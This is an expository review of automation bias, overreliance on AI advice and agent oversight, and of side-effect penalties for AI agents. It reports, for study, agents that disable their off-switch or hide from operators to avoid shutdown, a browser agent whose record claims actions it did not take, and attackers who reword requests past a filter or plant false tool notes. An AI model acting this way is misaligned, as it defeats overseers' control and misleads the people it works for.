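The formula also applies to a filter that looks for malicious requests to an AI system. This is an inference, since Parasuraman and colleagues had car radar in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them malicious, and its filter has the same two rates. It will flag 990 malicious requests and 99,990 innocent ones. If the owner blocks everything flagged, the service will reject about 100 innocent requests for each malicious one. If staff spend a minute on each flag, they will need more than 1,600 hours a day, and they will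 probably start to skim. If a second filter with the same rates checked only the flagged requests, and its errors were independent of the first filter's, about half of the requests it flagged would be malicious.

The comparison with radar is imperfect because a criminal rewords a request until it gets through, whereas an approaching car does not adjust its speed to fool the radar. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. They would also set off about 99 alarms, while 100 requests from an ordinary customer would set off one. Counting alarms by account is therefore much more informative than judging each request alone, although a criminal can weaken this method by opening more accounts.

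### Matching the two vocabularies

The table sets the two fields' terms side by side.

| Term | Who acts | What they intend | Who is harmed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use ("misuse" in most AI safety writing) | A user, an intruder or the owner | Harm, or a gain at others' expense | Mostly other people | Refusals, monitoring, limits on access |
| Overreliance ("misuse" in automation research) | An operator or user | To get the task done | The user, and people who depend on the user's work | Honest information about reliability, and time and practice to check |
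| Disuse | An operator or user | To avoid wasted effort | The same people, who lose the machine's help | Fewer false alarms, graded warnings |
| Abuse of automation | A designer or manager | To save money or improve output | Operators, and people who depend on them | Planning the human job before automating |
| Side effect | The system, while doing its task | Nobody needs to intend the harm | Anyone within the system's reach | Testing, better objectives, limits on actions |

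In these columns, the two meanings of "misuse" have almost nothing in common except that the person acting may be a user. Abuse of automation has a closer match in AI taxonomies, since a manager's disregard for how automation affects staff resembles *TASRA*'s "willful indifference".

Malicious use and overreliance can combine, because an attacker can exploit a victim's trust. Someone who plants a false "safety check present" note in a code analyser's output is using the system maliciously, the engineer who believes the note without verifying it is relying on the system too much, and the harm requires both. Automation researchers knew about hostile interference, although their main scheme leaves it out. Lee and See cite a 2001 study by Bisantz and Seong in which sabotage and ordinary faults affected operators' trust differently, and they suggest that some systems should help operators distinguish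 between the two.

### Where AI schemes put overreliance

AI taxonomies mostly list overreliance separately from malicious use. The repository that Slattery and colleagues compiled at MIT has one domain for malicious actors and another for human-computer interaction, which includes "overreliance and unsafe use". Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias under risks to human autonomy, which they class as systemic risks. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat automation bias as a safety problem that can erode a user's control over a system. The *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), from IBM, has a single entry for over- and under-reliance, which closely matches the 1997 pair of misuse and disuse.

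The MIT category is wider than anything in the older scheme. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that uses the category, describes it as covering emotional dependence on AI systems, inappropriate use in emergencies and the exploitation of trust by malicious actors. The idea of calibrated trust does not help much with lonely users, because it is hard to say how much affection a chatbot's performance warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the machine replace one's own thinking. Either can occur without the other.

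One expert in the survey holds deployers responsible if they have methods for reducing overreliance and choose not to use them, which would be called abuse in the 1997 vocabulary.

Companies also use the word "overreliance". *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Microsoft notice about its 365 Copilot assistant that lists physical harm and "product abandonment" among the possible results of overreliance. Overreliance can therefore lead to disuse, when users stop using a product after a bad experience. SAP's policy requires its developers to avoid encouraging users' affection for a system, which addresses the emotional part of the category.

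### Texts that join the meanings

A few writers use "misuse" for both meanings. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, call overreliance "a specific form of misuse", and define misuse as using AI either with harmful intentions or inappropriately. Their examples include the lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had invented. But they make little use of this definition in the rest of their argument. They place overreliance under the safe operation of AI systems, recommend educating users about it, and treat malicious use separately as a problem that needs defences against determined attackers.

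Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide misuse into a safety sense and a security sense. In the safety sense, a system's own shortcomings cause harm during ordinary use, as when a user relies on wrong medical advice from a language model. In the security sense, someone deliberately exploits the system, for instance by giving a model text that makes it bypass its filters and write malicious code. The safety sense differs somewhat from Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) account of misuse, which blames a mismatch between the operator's reliance and the machine's ability, because Lin and colleagues put the fault mainly in the machine. In the older sense, a user who forgot a tool's known 5% error rate could still misuse it, even if the tool performed exactly as described.

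Misuse also has a legal meaning. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. EU machinery law already used the phrase. The definition does not mention motive. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must evaluate the dangers of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

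If the flaw-finder were a high-risk system, a customer who ran it on a live hospital network against the manual's advice would be a clear example of foreseeable misuse. A criminal who rented it would arguably be another, since the seller can easily foresee criminal use. The firm that believed the tool's clean report fits the term least well, because it used the tool for the purpose the seller intended and then trusted the result too much.

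The EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias. Its article on cybersecurity covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. The Act uses "misuse" broadly, for departures from a system's purpose, and sets separate duties for excessive trust and for attack.

Qi and colleagues expect intention to affect who is liable in the United States. A company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, partly because the industry has no settled standard for resisting such attacks.

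### Why the meanings are better kept apart

Separate terms are useful mainly because a remedy for one problem often does nothing for the other. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect errors caused by random noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. But an enemy who alters the message can also compute a new checksum, so to detect tampering Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

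Accidents and attacks also call for different mathematics. Qi and colleagues explain that for accidents, an engineer can estimate how often each failure occurs and minimise the average loss, but for attacks, the engineer has to minimise the worst loss an attacker could cause. A fault that appears by accident once in a million uses may appear every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. A safeguard that attackers can defeat may still prevent many honest mistakes, so anyone who tests it with only one kind of user in mind will misjudge it.

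*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main kinds of remedy for overreliance. One makes users consider the evidence themselves, for instance by requiring some thought before they can accept an answer. The other helps them understand the system and its reliability, usually through explanations. Neither would hinder the criminal who rented the flaw-finder, because he is already thinking carefully. Explaining where the tool looks and what it tends to miss might even help a burglar. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can expose weaknesses to attackers.

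The remedies can also conflict over who has authority. Parasuraman and Riley want operators to be able to overrule the machine, but defences against malicious use often limit the operator's power because the operator may be the threat.

The best argument for one broad word is that narrow ones leave gaps. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues use this case to argue that regulators should name both safety and cybersecurity. That seems right, but the case also counts against the broad word, because the device makers had a general duty to manage risk and still overlooked attackers.

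Some users will fit neither category, whatever the categories are called. Qi and colleagues mention people who provoke a chatbot into offensive replies out of curiosity or for fun. These people are hardly criminals, and they are not relying on the machine for anything.

The literatures also differ in the users they consider. The older work mostly studied trained operators of equipment closed to the public, such as cockpits, ships' bridges and process plants, along with students using simplified versions. Exceptions included studies of drivers and online shoppers, but in 2004 Lee and See still described trust in home automation and personal robots as likely to become critical. Training also changes how people behave. In one comparison Lee and See cite, students were more confident in themselves than pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, perhaps because the pilots knew automation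 better. Results from a cockpit may therefore be a poor guide to what an untrained user does with a chatbot, and the error could go in either direction.

A cockpit instrument has a fixed job and a manual, and its operator has an employer who can require practice. General-purpose AI systems come with none of these by default. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that a system that converses fluently on everything can seem competent at everything, which makes it harder to learn where it is weak. Even specialised tools are now used by people other than their intended users. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), researchers who built AI models to predict survival and side effects in head and neck cancer report that patients, their families, and clinicians around the world consult the public versions for help with decisions.

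*Healthy skepticism in AI* also describes a court that rejected the argument that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. An airline can send a complacent pilot back to the simulator, but nobody can retrain the public that way, so the people who design and sell open systems bear more of the responsibility for preventing overreliance.

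## Experiments on people who rely on automation

Experimenters usually study overreliance by giving people an imperfect machine and counting how many of its mistakes they catch. They began with simulated cockpits and control rooms, and have since tested doctors, data workers and programmers who use AI. People often miss the failures of a machine they have grown used to, especially when they have other work to do. Researchers are much less certain how often this causes harm outside the laboratory, partly because they make the machines in their experiments fail unusually often.

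### Three tasks at once

For years, pilots and accident investigators had blamed accidents on complacency before anyone produced it in a laboratory. Thackray and Touchstone tried to produce it in 1989. Their volunteers watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, some of them with an automated aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late, but volunteers who had it caught the conflicts about as well as those who didn't. However, watching the display was their only task, which is rarely true in a real control room.

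In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers spent four 30-minute sessions at a personal computer, keeping a moving target centred and managing fuel by hand. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. It missed some, which the volunteers had to notice themselves.

For some volunteers the monitor caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout, and for others about 56%. For the rest it switched between these two rates every ten minutes, so the average rate was the same in the constant and changing arrangements. People with a constant monitor caught only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a changing one caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

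In another experiment, volunteers had only the engine monitor to watch. They caught nearly all its failures, whether or not its reliability changed. So people could see the failures and knew how to respond. The volunteers with three tasks seem to have missed them because they were attending to the other two and had little reason to look back at a monitor that behaved consistently. This would also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little.

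No airline would accept an engine monitor that missed one malfunction in eight, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks were less likely to catch the failure than people who only had to monitor, and they were less likely to catch it late in the session than early. So complacency does not depend on frequent failures, although the researchers could measure it only roughly with one failure per person.

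### Omission, commission and attention

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured errors of omission and commission in students who flew a simple flight simulator. Some students had a decision aid, and all students had gauges that the experimenters had described as completely reliable. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

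In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks checks a machine less often when it seems reliable and spends the time on manual work. The habit reinforces itself, as trust does in Lee and See's account, but noticing a failure can interrupt the cycle. How quickly the habit develops depends on the machine's reliability, the workload and the operator's personality.

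The same cycle can lead to errors of commission, because an operator who has stopped checking will accept bad advice along with good. But some people look up the correct information and still follow the wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as looking without seeing, where a person looks at the right gauge but does not take in the reading. The attention account seems weaker here, since an experimenter can't easily tell whether someone failed to take in the reading or took it in and trusted the machine more.

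Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

### Is complacency a folk notion?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks that "complacency" explains very little. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts. Explanations based on complacency are also hard to refute. If an investigator concludes that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault, no finding could count against the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel also object that researchers apply such words to new settings without checking that they still fit.

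Neville Moray made a related, more technical criticism. A person watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often a good observer should look at the display and then find that the person looked less often.

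Parasuraman and Manzey agree that researchers need to measure monitoring itself, and reply that some have. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers and linked missed conflicts to fewer looks at the radar display. The experiments also tested predictions that could have failed. If complacency were only a name for missing failures, nobody could have used it to predict that people would catch the same failures once the other tasks were gone.

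The reply seems sound for experiments that recorded where people looked or what they checked. The 1993 experiment counted detections, so it is more open to Moray's objection. However, an ideal monitor's limits would hardly explain why changing the pattern of failures more than doubled the detection rate. Dekker's criticism still applies to accident reports, because investigators know the outcome but rarely know how often the crew should have looked.

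### Advice from AI systems

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. An AI system supposedly suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table gives the share of images that radiologists rated correctly. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that radiologists would behave the same way however often the system was wrong.

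| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Overall, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced group, which had only five members, got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This result is a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed, because a real system might be wrong much less often. The last column shows that with a system that was wrong one time in 20, the inexperienced radiologists would do almost as well as they did with correct advice. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since radiologists who rarely saw an error might check less and catch even fewer of them.

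*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a "signal" that needs further testing. It contrasts these experiments with MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to mammogram readings with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The two results are compatible because MASAI measured whether a real system helped overall, errors included, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the advice was wrong.

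Doctors seem to have similar trouble with advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

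Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected scores only on those three, the average loss on them would be about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

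Every physician in that trial had access to AI advice, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with an occasionally wrong model than with none. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which were randomly assigned to include an AI assistant or not. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

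The assistant also ran during the unaided consultations, but the doctors could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case itself was misleading. The difference was not statistically significant. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as overreliance would have attributed to the assistant many errors that doctors make anyway. This is a reason to be careful with the mammogram results, because that study compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than aided readers with unaided ones.

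Doctors can also get too little help from a good model. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. An automation researcher might suspect disuse, but the physicians may also have asked the model poor questions.

Most of these studies are small, but *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 participants. They copied greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. For each table, they saw a suggested figure that they believed an AI system had produced, and decided whether it was right. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand and modelled the false ones on mistakes that language models made in earlier work. They varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to supply a correction when they reported an error,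 and whether accuracy earned a bonus, which made eight conditions.

Participants who had to supply a correction reported fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Attitudes towards AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted accuracy better than age or other personal details, and sceptics caught more errors. The studies that Parasuraman and Riley cited in 1997 had found no link between attitudes and reliance, but those studies measured whether operators chose to switch automation on, while everyone in this experiment got the suggestions and had to judge them. An employer could take the result as a reason to choose sceptical reviewers, but it doesn't show that making people sceptical would improve their work.

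### Overseeing agents

A doctor has to act on bad advice before it can do harm, but an agent has often already acted by the time its overseer looks. The overseer also has to judge work they didn't do themselves.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the check did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the result.

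Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have revealed the problem. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

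The researchers traced where each attempt broke down. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks. In 40 cases, they tested something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these the test produced evidence of the defect. But in five of the 35, the participant did not realise what the evidence on the screen meant, which closely resembles the failure Parasuraman and Manzey called looking without seeing. In another four of the 35, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

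A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the 1993 finding that people stay alert to a monitor whose reliability keeps changing. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

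The 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. A programmer whose own payment system was at risk might do better. On the other hand, the code was short and a third of the tasks contained a hidden fault, so participants had less to read than an engineer reviewing a large project, and faults were more common.

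*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and shows its user a running record of its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised three errands at once. One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another errand, a participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket had only two.

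The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, which is weak evidence that each step succeeded. But participants felt lost when a summary left out the process, so the designers could not simply remove it.

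Some of this also happens at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks, and examines how software developers actually supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers in that study treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the same shortcut.

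Mitchell and colleagues think oversight gets worse with time, because agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve (approval fatigue), and because people who hand over their work lose the skill they would need to judge it. They base this argument on earlier research, not a new experiment, and a laboratory session of an hour or two could hardly test it. Sánchez cites one relevant colonoscopy study. Doctors working without AI found a certain kind of growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, something other than the detector could have caused the drop.

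### A language model in the operator's place

Language models can also rely too much on the tools they consult. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false assurances from a code analyser misled models more than false alarms did, and the models' written answers suggest why. DeepSeek's chat model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When given an assurance, it tended to repeat the claim without discussing it further.

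When the researchers directly asked the same model to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually spot a false assurance but had not checked for one before being asked. Similarly, the volunteers in 1993 could detect engine failures well when they were watching for them.

The resemblance may be superficial. Complacency in people seems to require experience with the machine, and the volunteers became less watchful over about 20 minutes. The models accepted the analyser's false assurances even though they audited each function separately and had no earlier experience that could lead them to trust it, or to tire of its false alarms as human operators do.

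### What helps

Researchers have tried exposing operators to automation failures during training. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people whose decision aid had occasionally failed in practice sessions later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnosis, though some still followed a wrong one. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues also improved after seeing their results halfway through, fixing 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

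Seeing a tool fail can also make people less willing to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five.

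Participants sensibly bid less after five failures than after one, but only by 6 cents. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The low bids aren't necessarily a mistake, since participants may have doubted their own ability to instruct the tool or disliked the gamble. Still, a few examples of success and failure may not be enough for people to match their reliance to what a tool can do.

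Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averages of the judgments of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

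This is encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the physician might check even less.

A designer can also require people to think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar requirements reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. A company that chooses its product by customer satisfaction would tend to reject those designs. The result of *Bias in the Loop* suggests that the kind of effort also matters. Making people write a correction adds work only for those who report an error, while making them think first delays everyone equally.

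Better displays have had mixed results. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but a display that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could easily do harm.

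Liu and Gao had little success with instructions to language models. Rewording the analyser's assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but the gain on a new set was small and could have been chance. Sending a separate request before the audit, asking the model to check every claim, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, but a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of requests, but a company can require it every time, which is harder to do with tired employees.

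Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes that take longer to test, such as rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and having them practise the skills used in the work they supervise. They also recommend that developers add pauses at important points. These proposals follow reasonably from the older research on attention, but a company that adopted them would still need to measure whether its staff caught more errors.

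These remedies all depend on the user wanting to catch the machine's mistakes. No participant in these experiments was trying to harm anyone, so the results don't show how many people would use AI maliciously or what would stop them. The researchers who planted false advice acted partly as an attacker would, but they chose the errors in advance and did not adapt them to what each participant noticed.

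## Experiments on side effects of AI agents

Overreliance does harm when a person fails to catch a machine's mistake, whereas a side effect can do harm before anyone has a chance to check, even if the machine completes its task correctly.

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended, because an objective that rewards one thing gives no weight to anything else. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A random change to a tidy office, for example, will probably make it worse. They also note that very different tasks can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a general method might work for both without a list of everything breakable.

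A general method for limiting side effects needs a measure of how much an agent has disturbed its surroundings. Some natural candidates fail, including empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent's actions can control its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A penalty on empowerment might even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

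### Measuring lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures an agent's side effects by which states the agent can no longer reach.

1. Choose a baseline s′, which is a state of the world to compare with, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.
2. For every possible state x, work out how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from the current state s. Reachability R(s; x) is 1 if the world is already in state x and 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise, each step on the way usually lowers the score a little.
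3. Find how much reachability each state has lost, ignoring gains, and average the losses over all N states: d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).
4. Subtract β · d from the task reward, where β sets how much lost options matter.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of five squares in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken. The room then has ten possible states. The robot can reach all ten while the vase is whole, but only the five with a broken vase after it breaks. If distance is ignored, breaking the vase lowers the reachability of half the states from 1 to 0, so d is 0.5. Going around the vase keeps every state reachable, so d is 0. If the shortcut through the vase earns 10 points and the detour earns 9, then with β = 4 the shortcut is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 points, and the robot takes the detour.

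An older measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other 99. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for more damage, but the increase is small in a room like this one. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the robot can still reach, so d is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for a hundred. The penalty for breaking all hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

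Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its real task. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with what the agent could earn if it first did nothing. In an averaged form, the agent's reward becomes

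R(s, a) − λ · average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|.

The table applies this to the robot, treating each route as a single action. All the numbers are invented.

| | Do nothing | Shortcut through the vase | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for "display the vase" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Q for "reach the window" | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Q for "reach the door" | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | (8 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 3 | (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 |
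| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The detour wins by a point. With λ = 0.5 the routes tie, and with a lower λ the agent breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues' own formula divides the summed changes by the sum of the do-nothing values, which is 20 here, instead of by the number of goals, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalties would then be 0.45 and 0.15, and λ would have to exceed about 3.3 for the agent to avoid breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues loosely suggest that λ reflects how much the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

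The detour is also penalised for making the door easier to reach. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to deter an agent from avoiding shutdown. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any goal. Hiding from its operators would therefore count as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The auxiliary goals need not include protecting whatever the designer wants kept safe. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent cautious. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. An agent that wrecks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designer should have specified.

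### The choice of baseline

Both measures depend on the baseline they compare the agent's world with. As with the robot and the vase, using the starting state as the baseline gives an agent a reason to resist changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

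Comparing the agent's effects with a world in which it never acted solves that problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A repair agent rewarded for bringing a failed server back online could have a similar reason to take it down again.

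Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent is then penalized for each change only once and gains nothing by undoing it. But this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline and brings no penalty. To catch such effects, the researchers predict how events would unfold after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the two. In a test on a bank's network, that would mean predicting that a harmless-looking command will fill a disk and crash a server an hour later.

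No baseline distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs just as irreversibly. Their solution is to make the reward for the omelette large enough to outweigh the penalty. This works if the designer has set the reward and the penalty sensibly, but an agent would also break the vase if the shortcut brought enough reward. A penalty that is too strong prevents useful work. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never finished its task by reaching the goal, because finishing ended the game and with it the agent's ability to do anything else.

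### From grids to language models

Turner and colleagues ran those tests on five small grid puzzles. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In another, it had to avoid bumping into a person who was pacing. The agent earned 1 point for the task, and the researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect without showing the agent the deduction. The simplest version of their agent failed a puzzle in which it could disable its own off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came too late to affect the penalty.

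Krakovna and colleagues also used small grids. They found that lost reachability and attainable utility, combined with the stepwise baseline, avoided the bad incentives they tested for. They don't claim to have solved the problem, since there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeLife, which followed in 2019, as a test of whether an agent destroys blocks of cells in its path.

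These tests are now mainly of historical interest. Their worlds were so small that the agents could learn a value for every state and action. A bank's network has too many states to list, so work on language-model agents has kept the comparison with a cautious alternative but replaced most other parts of the tests.

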